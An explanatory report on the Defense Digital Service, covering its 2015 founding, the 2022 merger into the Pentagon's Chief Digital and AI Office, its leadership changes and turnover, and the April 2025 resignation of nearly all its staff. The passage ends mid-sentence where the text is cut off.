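# Staff departures from the Defense Digital Service after its merger into the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office

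## What the Defense Digital Service was and what the merger changed

The Defense Digital Service (DDS) was a small team of software engineers, designers and product managers inside the US Department of Defense. The Pentagon founded it in November 2015 to bring people from technology companies into government for a few years at a time. Its director reported directly to the office of the Secretary of Defense until 2022, when the Pentagon merged DDS with three other data and artificial intelligence (AI) organizations to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Official papers also use "CDAO" for the head of that office. DDS changed directors more than once around the time of the merger, and a mass resignation followed in April 2025. Whether the merger drove people out, and whether it left the Pentagon with less software and AI talent, depends partly on what DDS lost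 in 2022.

### Technologists on short terms

Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, announced DDS on 18 November 2015 in a speech at George Washington University. It was one of the personnel reforms he called the Force of the Future, and its purpose was recruitment as much as technology. *Carter Details Force of the Future Initiatives* (Garamone, 2015) reported that technologists would come in for a set period or a single project. *Building the First Link to the Force of the Future*, a Department of Defense fact sheet for the speech, named the entrepreneur Chris Lynch as the team's first head. DDS was modeled on the US Digital Service, a White House team that grew out of the rescue of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website. According to a Department of Defense news story, Carter told the audience that a first team was already in the Pentagon, working on the transfer of electronic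 health records to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

DDS hired people for two years, could extend them for two more, and then expected them to return to the private sector, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Defense Digital Service Support of DoD Programs and Operations* (2024). Early recruits came from Google, Amazon, Shopify and Capital One, according to Cronin's *AF announces Defense Digital Service partnership* (2017), and DDS hired them through the US Digital Service's process. In the Department of Defense's *Defense Digital Service Emphasizes Results for Service Members*, Lynch called the job a "tour of duty for nerds." The team stayed small. Katie Olsen, its deputy director until the merger, put it at 50 to 60 people over seven years, Federal News Network reported in June 2022.

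Between November 2015 and July 2021, DDS started 92 projects, which the DoD Office of Inspector General calls "engagements," mostly at the request of other parts of the Pentagon. Some ran for six months to a year and produced working technology. In a "discovery sprint," four to six people spent up to a month observing an organization's problems with its systems, then wrote a report on what to do. Other engagements were emergency fixes or advice during a complicated purchase. Most engagements ended with a prototype, which the office that had requested it then had to fund and maintain. In choosing among requests, DDS considered whether the problem was a critical gap that endangered lives, whether the work would radically change how the department protected its troops and systems, and whether its own people had the right skills.

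One early project, Hack the Pentagon, was the federal government's first bug bounty, a program that pays outside hackers for reporting security flaws. DDS won approval for it in January 2016, and the Pentagon hired HackerOne, a company that already ran bounties for Yahoo and Twitter, to manage it. About 1,400 people registered, and 250 sent in at least one report. They found 138 genuine and distinct vulnerabilities, all of which the Pentagon's earlier tests had missed. DDS and the department's existing contractors fixed the flaws almost as fast as the reports came in. The program cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hackers, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. The Pentagon estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million. DDS also had to settle with the department's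 lawyers how to pay bounties, how to check participants' backgrounds, and whether government employees could collect.

### What independence meant in practice

Projects of this kind ran into rules that other offices had written. The DDS charter, the Department of Defense's *Director, Defense Digital Service (DDS)* (2017), set out what the DDS director could do about those rules. Carter approved the charter in January 2017, and the department amended it in December 2019.

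Under the charter, the Secretary of Defense picked the director, who reported directly to the immediate office of the Secretary and the Deputy Secretary. The director hired staff and selected projects after consulting the affected offices and in coordination with the Secretary or the Deputy. For these projects, other parts of the department had to give DDS access to the relevant information and computer systems, within the limits of law and security rules, and make sure the work went ahead without delay. The director could also write directly to the heads of other offices and, where appropriate, attend the Secretary's staff meetings.

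The reporting line mattered most when DDS, a team of a few dozen people, wanted a waiver. If a Pentagon policy stood in the way of a project, the director could ask the office that had issued the policy to waive it. That office had four business days to decide. If it refused, it had to document its reasons and send them promptly to the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary, the department's two most senior officials, for a final decision.

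DDS could use this power to ask and to appeal, but the authority to decide always belonged to someone else. The DoD Office of Inspector General later found that two former directors had nevertheless signed waivers on their own authority. DDS also relied on other agencies to buy goods and services, and on Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's administrative support agency, to handle its personnel paperwork, security clearances and finances.

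Federal News Network reported in December 2021 that DDS leaders tended to see their direct line to the Secretary's office as a key reason they could work quickly. The waiver rules make that plausible, but it is hard to check because DDS kept poor records. The inspector general's auditors could not determine whether the team had met its goals in five of the ten engagements they examined.

### The merger, step by step

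The Pentagon's plan became more ambitious over time. When a new office was first reported in November 2021, each organization seemed likely to stay independent, with its own leader, according to Breaking Defense's *Say goodbye to JAIC and DDS, as offices cease to exist* (2022).

Kathleen Hicks, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the order on 8 December 2021 and later attached it to a follow-up, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The December memorandum created the post of CDAO chief from 1 February 2022 and set 1 June as the latest date for full operation. It covered three organizations, and treated each differently:

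- The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's hub for adopting AI, would give way to the new office as its successor.
- The Chief Data Officer would work in line with the new office but, because of a 2020 law, go on reporting through the department's Chief Information Officer.
- DDS would get a new supervisor.

Hicks justified the merger by saying the department needed "stronger alignment and synchronization" to speed up military decisions and produce advanced capabilities. A senior official who briefed reporters anonymously said the Pentagon had set up the Chief Data Officer, the JAIC and DDS so that each operated "as if the others don't exist," Federal News Network reported. As a result, the official said, the offices missed chances to combine their work, and nobody could identify overlaps and gaps and set priorities accordingly. Neither Hicks nor the official criticized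 the quality of DDS's own projects.

On 1 February 2022 the CDAO reached initial operation, the first, partial stage of its work. John Sherman, the Chief Information Officer, ran it while the Pentagon looked for a permanent chief. FCW's *DOD debuts office to help It 'move faster' on AI* (2022) showed that much remained unsettled. In the memorandum she signed that day, Hicks added a fourth organization, the Office of Advancing Analytics, which was home to Advana, a large data platform that had begun in the Pentagon comptroller's office. She also gave the CDAO chief control over the components' people and resources.

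In a companion memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), Hicks left the under secretary for personnel in charge of talent management. The CDAO was to be an "advocate" for the digital workforce and to decide by June whether it should do more. The merger therefore put the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's best-known channel for recruiting technologists, inside an office whose role in recruitment was still undecided.

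By May, the Pentagon had dropped the idea of keeping separate offices under one chief. Breaking Defense reported that the JAIC, DDS and the Advana office would cease to exist as independent bodies on 1 June. Their staff would stay, but the CDAO would spread them across the new organization and remove the barriers between the old offices.

The Pentagon declared the CDAO fully operational on 1 June 2022, under Craig Martell, who had led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft. It also retired the names of the component organizations and set a target of 1 October 2022, four months later, for transferring their personnel and resources, according to Nextgov's *With New Hires, Pentagon’s AI Office Reaches Full Operating Capability* (2022).

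The new leaders presented the merger as growth at the CDAO's public symposium, held in the first days of the combined office. Margie Palmieri, Martell's deputy, compared it to companies merging to become more competitive. Olsen, now the deputy CDAO chief for digital services, called it a chance to "replicate and scale" the DDS way of working, Federal News Network reported.

### Who reported to whom, and who could ask for a waiver

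In the December memorandum, Hicks made the CDAO chief an "intervening supervisor" between DDS and the offices of the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. The DDS director, who had reported directly to those offices before the merger, now reported to the CDAO chief, who reported to the Secretary through the Deputy Secretary.

For DDS, the new post was plainly an added level of management, although the official who briefed reporters said the Pentagon was not thinking of it "as a management layer." The DDS charter provides that the director "directly reports" to the Secretary's office, which is hard to reconcile with Hicks's description of the arrangement as consistent with the charter.

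The merger's effect on waivers is less clear. The Department of Defense memorandum of 1 February 2022 authorized the CDAO chief to request them under the DDS charter, with the same deadline for an answer. Hicks did not write that the DDS director could no longer request them, but elsewhere in the memorandum she gave the CDAO chief the existing authorities of all the components. The DoD Office of Inspector General later wrote that Hicks had "extended" the authorization to the CDAO chief, which could mean that the director kept it too. But Radha Plumb, the CDAO chief in 2024, told the auditors that the process had passed from the DDS director to the CDAO when the office was created, and that every CDAO directorate would now follow a single procedure under the office's own cybersecurity authorizing official.

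Plumb's account probably describes the practice better, since Plumb ran the office. By that account, a DDS team whose work conflicted with a policy had to persuade its own parent organization before anyone took the request to the office that owned the policy. An appeal to the Secretary or the Deputy was still formally possible, but the DDS director no longer controlled access to it.

### A name and a charter that outlasted the merger

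The Pentagon retired the name "Defense Digital Service" in June 2022. The team became the Directorate for Digital Services, which preserved the initials DDS. MeriTalk, a trade publication, wrote in early 2023 that DDS had "kept its acronym" when the CDAO absorbed it, and DefenseScoop called it the "refreshed" directorate in a headline that February. The team's leader served as both DDS director and deputy CDAO chief, according to DefenseScoop. Jinyoung Englund, who held both roles in an acting capacity, wrote in *The rebels won*, a recruiting post on the team's website, "Same awesome team, newish name, much larger mission." The post invited laid-off technology workers to "join DDS and CDAO." A later version of the website restored the full original name, with Jennifer Hay as director.

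Anyone who left the Directorate for Digital Services counts as having left DDS, but a change of title from DDS director to deputy CDAO chief does not count as a departure.

Hicks had asked for a draft CDAO charter by 1 June 2022, the day the office became fully operational. The DoD Office of Inspector General noted that in January 2024 there was still no CDAO charter and the DDS charter remained in force. DDS thus worked under both a directive for a team that reported straight to the Secretary's office and memoranda that placed it inside another organization.

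The contradiction ended on 18 November 2024, when Hicks approved the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024). This charter cancelled the DDS charter and the merger memoranda, and it mentions DDS only in the title of the cancelled directive. The CDAO chief, who now reported directly to the Secretary, was to maintain a "cadre of commercially experienced digital services experts." The cadre was to support digital services "that enable data, analytics, and AI solutions," a narrower remit than DDS had under its 2017 charter, which was to improve the Pentagon's digital services in general. The list of the CDAO chief's powers includes no right to request waivers, no four-day deadline and no appeal to the Secretary against a refusal.

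## Who left between 2021 and 2023, and how much turnover was normal

DDS changed leaders three times between June 2021 and August 2023. Brett Goldstein left about six months before Hicks ordered the merger. Katie Savage left for Maryland's state government in January 2023, seven months after the Pentagon declared the merger complete. Jinyoung Englund moved to another part of the CDAO that August. Savage is therefore the only one of the three who could have left the Pentagon because of the merger.

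| Head of DDS | In charge | Next job | Left the Pentagon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brett Goldstein | June 2019 to June 2021 | Consultant on cybersecurity and emerging technology | Left its staff, but planned to advise it |
| Katie Savage | June 2021 to January 2023, at first as acting director | Maryland's secretary of information technology | Yes |
| Jinyoung Englund | January to August 2023, as acting director | Chief strategy officer of the CDAO's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate | No |

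### Three changes of director

Goldstein succeeded Chris Lynch, the founding director, on 24 June 2019 and stayed for two years. FedScoop's *Brett Goldstein to step down as Defense Digital Service director in June* described him as cycling out of the job and planning to work as a consultant to the Department of Defense. Army Times' *Pentagon tech boss used unauthorized app for official communications* (2021) also reported that his two-year term had ended. In the month he left, the DoD Office of Inspector General published its investigation of 30 complaints against him. Its *Report of Investigation* (2021) did not substantiate the charge that he mistreated subordinates, but found that he had used Signal, a messaging app the Pentagon had not authorized, for official business.

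His deputy, Katie Olson, took over as acting director. Federal News Network spelled her name "Katie Olsen" when it quoted her on the merger, and FedScoop later profiled her as Katie Savage. She had joined DDS in 2019 as chief of staff and become deputy director in 2020, according to ExecutiveGov's *Katie Olson to Temporarily Succeed Brett Goldstein as Defense Digital Service Director* (2021). Her appointment became permanent around the time of the 2022 reorganization.

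In January 2023 Wes Moore, Maryland's governor-elect, chose Savage to run the state's information technology. StateScoop's *Maryland governor-elect picks Defense Digital Service director to lead state IT* reported that the job was open because her predecessor had stepped down as the outgoing governor's term ended. She became acting secretary on 18 January and secretary on 2 March, according to the Maryland Manual's *Department of Information Technology* (2024). The change of governor adequately explains the timing. Savage had also served more than three years at DDS, where term appointments normally lasted four at most. She may have had private reasons related to the merger, but press reports of her move gave the Maryland job as the reason.

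Englund, previously the DDS chief of staff, then ran the team for seven months. In February, DefenseScoop's *New leaders take the helm of Pentagon’s refreshed Directorate for Digital Services* reported that she was still acting director and that Jennifer Hay would be her principal deputy. Hay replaced her in August, when Englund moved to the Algorithmic Warfare Directorate to draw up a strategy for the CDAO's data, analytics and AI platforms.

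Englund left DDS and wrote that she was joining its alumni, but she stayed at the CDAO. After nearly four years on the team, she too was close to the usual limit. People who left DDS did not necessarily leave public service. In *DDS x AI Village for DEF CON 31*, Englund estimated that about a third of the people who had worked at DDS since 2015 had gone on to leadership roles across the US government, although her examples also included academia and the defense industry. She gave no figures to support the estimate.

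Hay was promoted from within, but she had joined DDS only that January, according to GovCon Wire's *Jennifer Hay Appointed Director of Defense Digital Service* (2023), after jobs that included head of global government relations at the AI company DataRobot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s CDAO names new leadership for digital services team* (2023) traced her work in the Department of Defense back to 2002. Nextgov's *Defense Digital Service elevates top deputy to serve as director* (2023) described her new team as a rapid response unit of software engineers, data scientists and others. By then DDS had had four heads in 26 months, which is a lot for a small team even if each change had an ordinary explanation.

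### Traces of the team's size

The announcements of these changes cover only leaders and don't include the number of engineers, designers and product managers who left in 2022 and 2023, so the next best evidence is the size of the team.

DDS had about 80 people before the merger. Vergun (2020), in *'SWAT team of nerds' tackles tough tech challenges*, reported 82 in October 2020. WorkScoop's *DDS 2.0* reported roughly 80 in March 2021, and Goldstein said he never wanted the team to be much bigger. Savage also said about 80 in the WE'RE IN! podcast episode *Defense Digital Service Acting Director Katie Olson on drones, DEF CON*, recorded after the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2021.

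Figures after that are hard to use. An undated speaker biography for the Billington cybersecurity summit describes Savage as leading an "80-person" team. It also calls her deputy CDAO chief, a post that did not exist before February 2022 and that she left in January 2023. But the number may come from an older version, since the biography still presents a COVID-19 symptom checker as current work. MeriTalk wrote only that she had led "dozens" of programmers, designers, engineers and data scientists. Savage's own figure of 50 to 60 people over seven years may be an average, so it does not show that the team had shrunk by the time of the merger.

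By April 2025, the month of the mass resignation, DDS had 14 people. If it really had 80 in 2022, it lost more than four-fifths of its staff in about three years. These two figures don't show when the losses happened. DDS could have lost about two people a month throughout, or it could have been stable until early 2025 and then lost most of its staff.

The numbers also don't show why the reported headcount fell. Some people may have dropped out of the DDS count without changing employers, as the CDAO spread staff across the new organization. Others may have finished their terms and not been replaced. The counts may also cover different groups. When the DoD Office of Inspector General investigated Goldstein, DDS included civilian employees, contractors, and people on loan from the military services and other Pentagon agencies. A count that left out contractors and loaned staff would make the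 team look smaller even if nobody had left.

In *cheers to you and 2022*, a holiday letter from inside the team, Savage (2022) thanked staff and their families for a year of work that included visas for Afghans who had worked with the US military, software for coordinating aid to Ukraine, and new bug bounties. Outside researchers in one bounty, Hack the U.S., filed 349 reports that the department could act on. DDS staff had also spent months at military headquarters in Europe. The team is therefore unlikely to have emptied out by December 2022. Savage did not mention departures, though a holiday letter would be unlikely to include them.

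### How much turnover to expect without a merger

DDS hired people for fixed terms, so some would have left even without the 2022 merger. Attributing departures to the merger would require showing that more people left than those terms alone would explain.

The team had already gone through one large turnover. Lynch left in May 2019 and founded a defense company, Rebellion Defense, and many early members followed him there. Others had finished their terms or were exhausted from working on JEDI, a planned $10 billion cloud computing contract that the Pentagon had transferred to its Chief Information Officer in 2018. "We had to immediately start rebuilding the team," Savage told WorkScoop.

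By March 2021 DDS had hired more than 60 people. Goldstein said the team had doubled in size, which would mean growth from about 40 to about 80. If so, roughly 20 of the 60 hires replaced people who left during those two years, in addition to the group that had left with Lynch. Goldstein later told investigators that morale had been "pretty low" when employees were leaving. He attributed the difficulties of the period, which predated the CDAO, to a new style of leadership, harder projects, a growing workload and the pandemic.

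A simple calculation gives a sense of what the terms alone would do. It is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened at DDS. Suppose that people had joined at evenly spaced dates, that everyone served exactly two years, and that nobody renewed. On 1 February 2022, when the CDAO began work, the time they had left would range evenly from zero to 24 months. Eighteen months later, in August 2023, everyone who had started that period with less than 18 months to go would have left:

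18 ÷ 24 = 75%

If everyone had instead renewed for another two years, so that each person served four, the share would be half as large:

18 ÷ 48 = 37.5%

If half of each group of recruits renewed, the average stay would be three years, and departures over 18 months would equal 50% of the team. For a team of 80, that is 40 departures, compared with 60 if nobody renewed and 30 if everyone did. In any of these cases, a former employee who returned after 18 months would find many old colleagues gone, even without a merger.

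Real hiring was less even than this. Most of the people DDS recruited for its rebuilding arrived between mid-2019 and March 2021. Two-year terms that began then would end between mid-2021 and March 2023, and four-year stays would end between mid-2023 and March 2025. A burst of departures soon after the merger could therefore result from the burst of hiring before it.

The size of the team also depends on how fast it replaces people. If DDS had stopped hiring in February 2022 and everyone served four years, again with evenly spaced starting dates, a team of 80 would shrink to 14 in about 40 months, close to the 38 months between February 2022 and April 2025. Slow recruitment could therefore account for much of the decline even if nobody left early. This is not a reconstruction of what happened, because DDS did hire people during that time, including Hay.

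Personnel data could show whether departures exceeded normal turnover. The data would need to cover everyone at DDS in the years before and after February 2022, with each person's start date, scheduled end date, actual departure date and next job. A rise in the share who left before their terms ended would point to unusual turnover, as would a fall in the share who stayed for a second term, provided that DDS had kept offering extensions. Washington Headquarters Services, which handled the paperwork, is the most likely place to find such records.

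Even normal turnover caused problems at DDS. Between August 2021 and February 2024, auditors from the DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed DDS projects and found that some of the responsible project managers had left. Because DDS officials "transition every 2 years" and kept inadequate records, newcomers knew little about what their predecessors had done. The frequent turnover and poor recordkeeping both predated the merger.

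### Still hiring in 2023

In 2022, after the merger, Savage told a conference that she had expected the economy and the spread of remote work to hurt government hiring, but they had helped it. She said many applicants had lost jobs in industry, and some technologists now wanted to serve longer than usual. Vincent, in *DDS chief urges feds to capitalize on shifting workplace expectations in recruitment*, gave the usual term as two to five years, slightly longer than the inspector general's two to four.

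Englund appealed to the same people in her 2023 recruiting post, *The rebels won*. With a recession apparently on the way, she wrote, "Unlike tech giants, we're hiring." She promised them "remote-first" work that they could do from a laptop, without going through boot camp.

The post is good evidence that DDS still wanted recruits about a year after the CDAO began work, and that its leaders were not openly winding the team down. It is much weaker evidence about departures, because Englund didn't say how many jobs were vacant, and a team that loses people every two years has to advertise whether or not it is in trouble. She also wrote about growing the team's talent, so some of the openings may have been new jobs.

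## What staff said about bureaucracy, leadership and access

A few months after Englund advertised for recruits, the CDAO's existing staff rated its leadership poorly in the Pulse Survey, a yearly questionnaire for the Pentagon's workforce. The CDAO first took part in 2023, and its leaders presented the results at an all-hands meeting on 10 May. DefenseScoop obtained the slides. *CDAO leadership responds to extremely low rating from personnel* reports that the CDAO's leadership rating was the only negative score in any category across the department.

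### The 2023 survey

The CDAO reported its results as net scores. A net score is the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones, so it runs from -100, if every answer is negative, to 100, if every answer is positive. Suppose that 30% of the answers about leadership were positive, 47% were negative and the other 23% were neutral:

30 − 47 = −17

That was the CDAO's actual leadership score, though the percentages are only an example and many others would give the same score. With the same share of neutral answers, the Pentagon's average leadership score of 25 would mean 51% positive and 26% negative. Switching a fifth of all answers from positive to negative would produce a gap as large as the one between the two scores.

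| Category | CDAO | Pentagon average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | -17 | 25 | -42 |
| Engagement | 27 | 55 | -28 |
| Culture | 49 | 61 | -12 |
| Enablement | 56 | 54 | +2 |

The CDAO's overall score was 27. DefenseScoop gave no score for a fifth category, development.

Craig Martell, the CDAO chief, said the leadership questions covered how well communication flowed across the organization and whether leaders acted early to address problems. The score therefore mainly reflects staff views of communication and management, and is weak evidence of whether they agreed with the CDAO's technical plans. The slides also showed that employees largely did not feel empowered by their leaders.

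Martell said the office had considered several circumstances when interpreting the answers: "merging four disparate organizations into one," turnover among leaders and employees, hiring for a new office, an organizational structure still under development, and inconsistent communication from leaders to staff. His mention of employee turnover is the closest thing from this period to an official acknowledgment that people were leaving, but he was describing the whole CDAO and gave no numbers. He also had a reason to emphasize the difficulties of a reorganization over the failings of the people running it.

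His remedies were mostly about communication. The leaders held an hour-long question-and-answer session with staff and promised biweekly updates, regular meetings in smaller groups, mentorship meetings, and training for supervisors and executives. They also planned internal surveys three times a year and a summer retreat on the office's culture.

Martell said that nearly the entire workforce and some contractors had responded. With that many responses, the result could not have come from a few unhappy people alone. The result is good evidence that dissatisfaction with leadership was common in the CDAO in early 2023.

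The survey is much less useful for judging what the merger did to DDS. The published results combine the staff of all four former organizations, so they do not show whether DDS employees were happier or unhappier than the rest. There was also no earlier CDAO survey to compare with, so the scores cannot show whether morale had fallen since 2022. The survey also left out anyone who had already quit because of the merger.

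The enablement score was slightly above the Pentagon average, which also makes it harder to conclude that staff felt thwarted in general. But neither Martell nor DefenseScoop explained what the questions in that category were.

### Four resignations outside DDS

Complaints about the Pentagon's bureaucracy had become public well before the survey. Four senior technologists announced their departures between September 2021 and April 2022, and all of them called for changes in how the department handled technology. None of the four worked for DDS, although their announcements came around the time of the merger.

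Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, was the most scathing. *In goodbye message, Chaillan unloads his frustrations over DoD’s technology culture, processes*, from Federal News Network, quotes his farewell LinkedIn post at length. He wrote that his office had no funding or authorized positions for that year or the next, and that he was tired of "continuously chasing support and money to do my job." He also objected to putting majors and lieutenant colonels with no experience in the field in charge of cloud or identity systems for as many as four million users, noting that the Air Force would not put a pilot in a cockpit without extensive training. He believed he could have fixed the department's basic computing problems in six months if his superiors had given him the power.

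Preston Dunlap, the first chief architect of the Air Force and Space Force, had a similar complaint about money and authority. When he arrived in 2019, he wrote, he found "no budget, no authority, no alignment of vision, no people," and a leaky ceiling. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Outgoing 1st Chief Architect Officer Offers 4 Steps* reported that he had signed on for two years and then agreed to a third. In Bloomberg's *Another Pentagon Official Exits* (2022), he called the Pentagon "the world's largest bureaucracy" and said it should stop fighting internal turf wars. While writing his resignation statement, he learned that the Pentagon IT help desk's phone lines were down.

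Jason Weiss, the Department of Defense's first chief software officer, wrote a farewell post that was mostly praise for his team, MeriTalk reported. In it he suggested that Congress consider making the job a Senate-confirmed position, so that a successor would have more power. He wished he had had more authority to direct change, according to Federal News Network's *How the Pentagon’s first chief software officer sees the state of software*. He also criticized the rules on "colors of money," which restrict each pot of funding to the purpose Congress gave it and make software hard to modernize. Some accounts of his departure make him sound more bitter than he was. Acquisition Talk's *DoD Chief Software Officer leaves post, outlines acquisition challenges* (2022) presented him as a typical outsider who discovers that he can't make a difference and leaves, in his case after 14 months.

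David Spirk, the chief data officer, was the only one of the four whose office became part of the CDAO. He left in March 2022, the month after the CDAO began work. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon’s Outgoing Data Boss Warns of Quantum Cyber Threats*, he urged the department to move faster against adversaries developing military tools with AI and other new technologies. He did not blame the merger, and told DefenseScoop he was comfortable leaving after two years because of the progress the department had made, including the creation of the CDAO, which he called "the future." In June he said the reorganization and Martell's new team were "exactly what the Department of Defense needs," according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon’s New AI Chief Vows to Crack ‘Bureaucratic Inertia’ on Tech Advances* (2022).

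The complaints about bureaucracy are credible, partly because officials who stayed agreed with them. Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told senators in April 2022 that the slow adoption of new technology was a "glaring weakness." Martell called the criticism from departed officials "valid" and "mostly correct" in his first interview as CDAO chief.

The complaints are weak evidence against the merger, though, and some of them support it. Chaillan left before Hicks ordered the merger, and Dunlap was describing what he had found three years earlier. Chaillan also wrote that he had spent three years trying to persuade teams across the department to "partner and merge work," and blamed their separation on officials' egos and thirst for power. The Pentagon made the same argument in milder terms when it created the CDAO.

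DDS staff had long complained about bureaucracy. In a 2019 account, *Fighting the Hiring Process Instead of Our Adversaries*, the team recalled a thriller in which the FBI hires a talented hacker on the spot, which they found the least believable part of the plot. "We know because we tried," they wrote. DDS still had direct access to the Secretary's office at that point, so that access had not prevented its trouble with hiring.

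### Did staff complain of losing access?

Some of the early DDS staff valued that access. In March 2021, before the Pentagon announced the merger, Lynch and Lewis (2021) recalled in *On the Digital Brink* that DDS had not known whether the Hack the Pentagon bug bounty was legal. The team went ahead only because it had "top cover" from Carter, and only after urgent conversations with the Justice Department. Chris Lynch knew this firsthand as the founding director, but he had left DDS in 2019, and he was describing the benefits of access while the team still had it.

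No DDS employee appears to have complained publicly that the merger cut the team off from the Pentagon's leaders. The idea that staff resented a loss of access is an inference from the new reporting line, which put the CDAO chief between DDS and the Secretary's office. The inference is reasonable because DDS had depended on a Secretary's protection for its best-known project, so it had something to lose when it moved down a level. By February 2025, an organizational chart from the CDAO (2025) listed DDS as one of many units, along with those for responsible AI, acquisition management and international engagement.

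Still, this is an inference rather than something staff said. The DDS leaders who commented publicly on the merger in 2022 and 2023 were positive about it. Savage saw a chance to spread the team's methods, and Englund titled her recruiting post *The rebels won*. Both were serving officials, and Englund was trying to attract applicants, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the engineers thought.

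DDS could appeal directly to the Secretary of Defense, but the Secretary's staff do not seem to have followed its work as closely as the charter suggests. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had no effective controls to ensure that DDS directors used their powers as intended.

One recorded complaint after the merger was that DDS had too much freedom. On 18 January 2023, someone told the Pentagon's hotline that CDAO officials, particularly those at DDS, were using unauthorized software under waivers they had granted themselves. The inspector general's auditors confirmed the allegation about the waivers. They did not identify the complainant, who may not have worked at DDS.

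The survey answers about poor communication come closer to a complaint about access, but they concerned the CDAO's own leaders. An engineer who felt that Martell's office ignored problems might have given the same answers even with a direct line to the Secretary.

### The resignations of April 2025

DDS staff first gave a full explanation of why they were leaving in April 2025, more than three years after the Pentagon placed the team under the CDAO. Politico reported that month that almost the whole team was resigning, and The Hill confirmed it. Twelve of the 14 staff, including the director, Jennifer Hay, took deferred resignation, a Trump administration offer that kept federal employees on the payroll until an agreed later resignation date. The other two were leaving separately. All 14 planned to leave by about 1 May, according to SOFX's *Pentagon Defense Digital Service to Shut Down as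 Entire Staff Resigns* (2025), which summarized both reports.

The staff's main grievance was with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk. DOGE had set out to automate work at the Pentagon and use more AI, and DDS staff expected to help. "We thought we were going to be called in," Hay told Politico, in remarks repeated by The Daily Beast's *Elite Pentagon Unit Resigns En Masse After Clashing With DOGE*. She said that expectation was why the team had stayed so long. DOGE left them out, and Hay described the remaining choice as "either we die quickly or we die slowly."

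Staff also had practical reasons to leave. A member of the team told The Hill that hiring freezes, the end of remote work and travel restrictions had left DDS unable to carry out its mission. These changes would have hurt DDS more than an ordinary Pentagon office, because Englund had used remote work to attract recruits and some projects had required months abroad.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a hiring freeze on 28 February 2025, which was a particular threat to DDS because its staff served short terms. A defense official quoted by the 315th Airlift Wing called the freeze a "passive attrition measure," meaning that the workforce would shrink as people left. If 14 people each stayed for the maximum of four years, three or four would leave in an average year, and DDS could not replace them during the freeze without an exemption. DefenseScoop reported that Margie Palmieri, the deputy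 CDAO chief, told staff in an email that the office would work out which pending hires qualified for an exemption. She also wrote that the CDAO had not dismissed any probationary employees so far.

Some of the team's problems were older. Politico also reported political infighting and earlier hiring freezes, according to TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning*. SOFX reported that DDS had struggled to stay fully staffed "in recent years." This is the best indication that part of the decline from about 80 people to 14 came before DOGE. Hegseth's freeze was less than two months old when the resignations became public, far too short a time for normal turnover to account for the loss of most of the team. But neither TechRadar nor SOFX gave dates or numbers for these earlier problems or connected them with the merger.

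Every employee whom Politico interviewed said they would have stayed if not for DOGE. TechRadar overstated this by attributing it to every employee at DDS. The Daily Beast attributed the news of the resignations to Hay and three other current members of the team, so the interviews may have covered only four of the 14. The employees' account is still plausible, because everyone still at DDS had been willing to work there under the CDAO, in some cases perhaps since the merger, and most of them left together within weeks of DOGE's arrival and the new restrictions. The offer of continued pay probably made the decision easier, especially for people whose appointments would have ended within a few years anyway.

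The reasons for leaving reported in April 2025 did not include the merger. It could have had an indirect effect, since a team with direct access to Defense Secretary Hegseth might have persuaded him to include it in DOGE's work. But DOGE's cuts also reached digital teams outside the Pentagon. At 18F, a software team in the General Services Administration, employees lost access to their email immediately after an overnight shutdown notice on 1 March. Being close to the top of government evidently gave little protection, since TechRadar reported firings and layoffs at the US Digital Service in the White House.

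The statements staff gave Politico in April 2025 explain the final resignations well, but they don't rule out different motives among people who left earlier. Anyone who quit DDS over the merger in 2022 or 2023 had left long before Politico contacted staff.

DDS staff disagreed somewhat about what would happen to their work. Hay said that the team had moved most of its active projects to other parts of the department. An unnamed colleague expected the Pentagon to abandon important efforts, including defenses against enemy drones. A Pentagon spokesperson told Politico that the CDAO would absorb DDS's functions. The CDAO had officially absorbed DDS in 2022, so the statement suggests that DDS had kept working as a distinct team inside the larger office. DDS announced on its website that it would stop updating the site on 1 May 2025 and directed visitors to the CDAO's page.

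## Whether the merger hurt the Pentagon's software and AI talent

The reasons DDS staff gave for resigning in 2025 are not enough to determine how the merger affected the Pentagon's wider supply of technologists. A reorganization can weaken recruitment without causing any resignations if good engineers stop applying. A team can also lose members in a reorganization while the department as a whole gains people who can build software. DDS had about 80 people at its largest reported size, while the Pentagon had roughly 760,000 civilian employees in early 2025, according to Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform*. The team mattered more for bringing in people who would not otherwise have worked for the military than for its size.

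### A small team with a direct line, or a larger office

One argument against the merger is that it weakened what DDS could offer recruits. Englund recalled Ash Carter's admission that he could not offer technologists money or glamor, "but we have a mission." A direct line to the Secretary made that offer more credible, because someone with authority could clear obstacles. An engineer who takes a pay cut for a two-year term and spends half of it waiting for permission gets little in return. On this view, each extra office that must approve a request makes the job less attractive, and the people with the best alternatives leave first.

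No named official or former employee appears to have made this whole argument about DDS in public. Chris Lynch had described the value of having senior leaders' protection, and DDS leaders credited their speed to their direct line to senior leaders, but they did not predict that a merger would drive engineers away.

Englund defended the merger in August 2023, writing that the team's methods would stay the same but its work would now have "a lasting, institutional impact," because the CDAO could rewrite policy, improve purchasing and recruit the right people. She compared the merger to a "Series A" investment, the money a start-up raises to grow once its idea has shown promise. Her argument addressed a real weakness of DDS, which usually built a prototype and then depended on another office to pay for it. A better policy also helps every office that follows it, not just the one project a waiver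 would cover.

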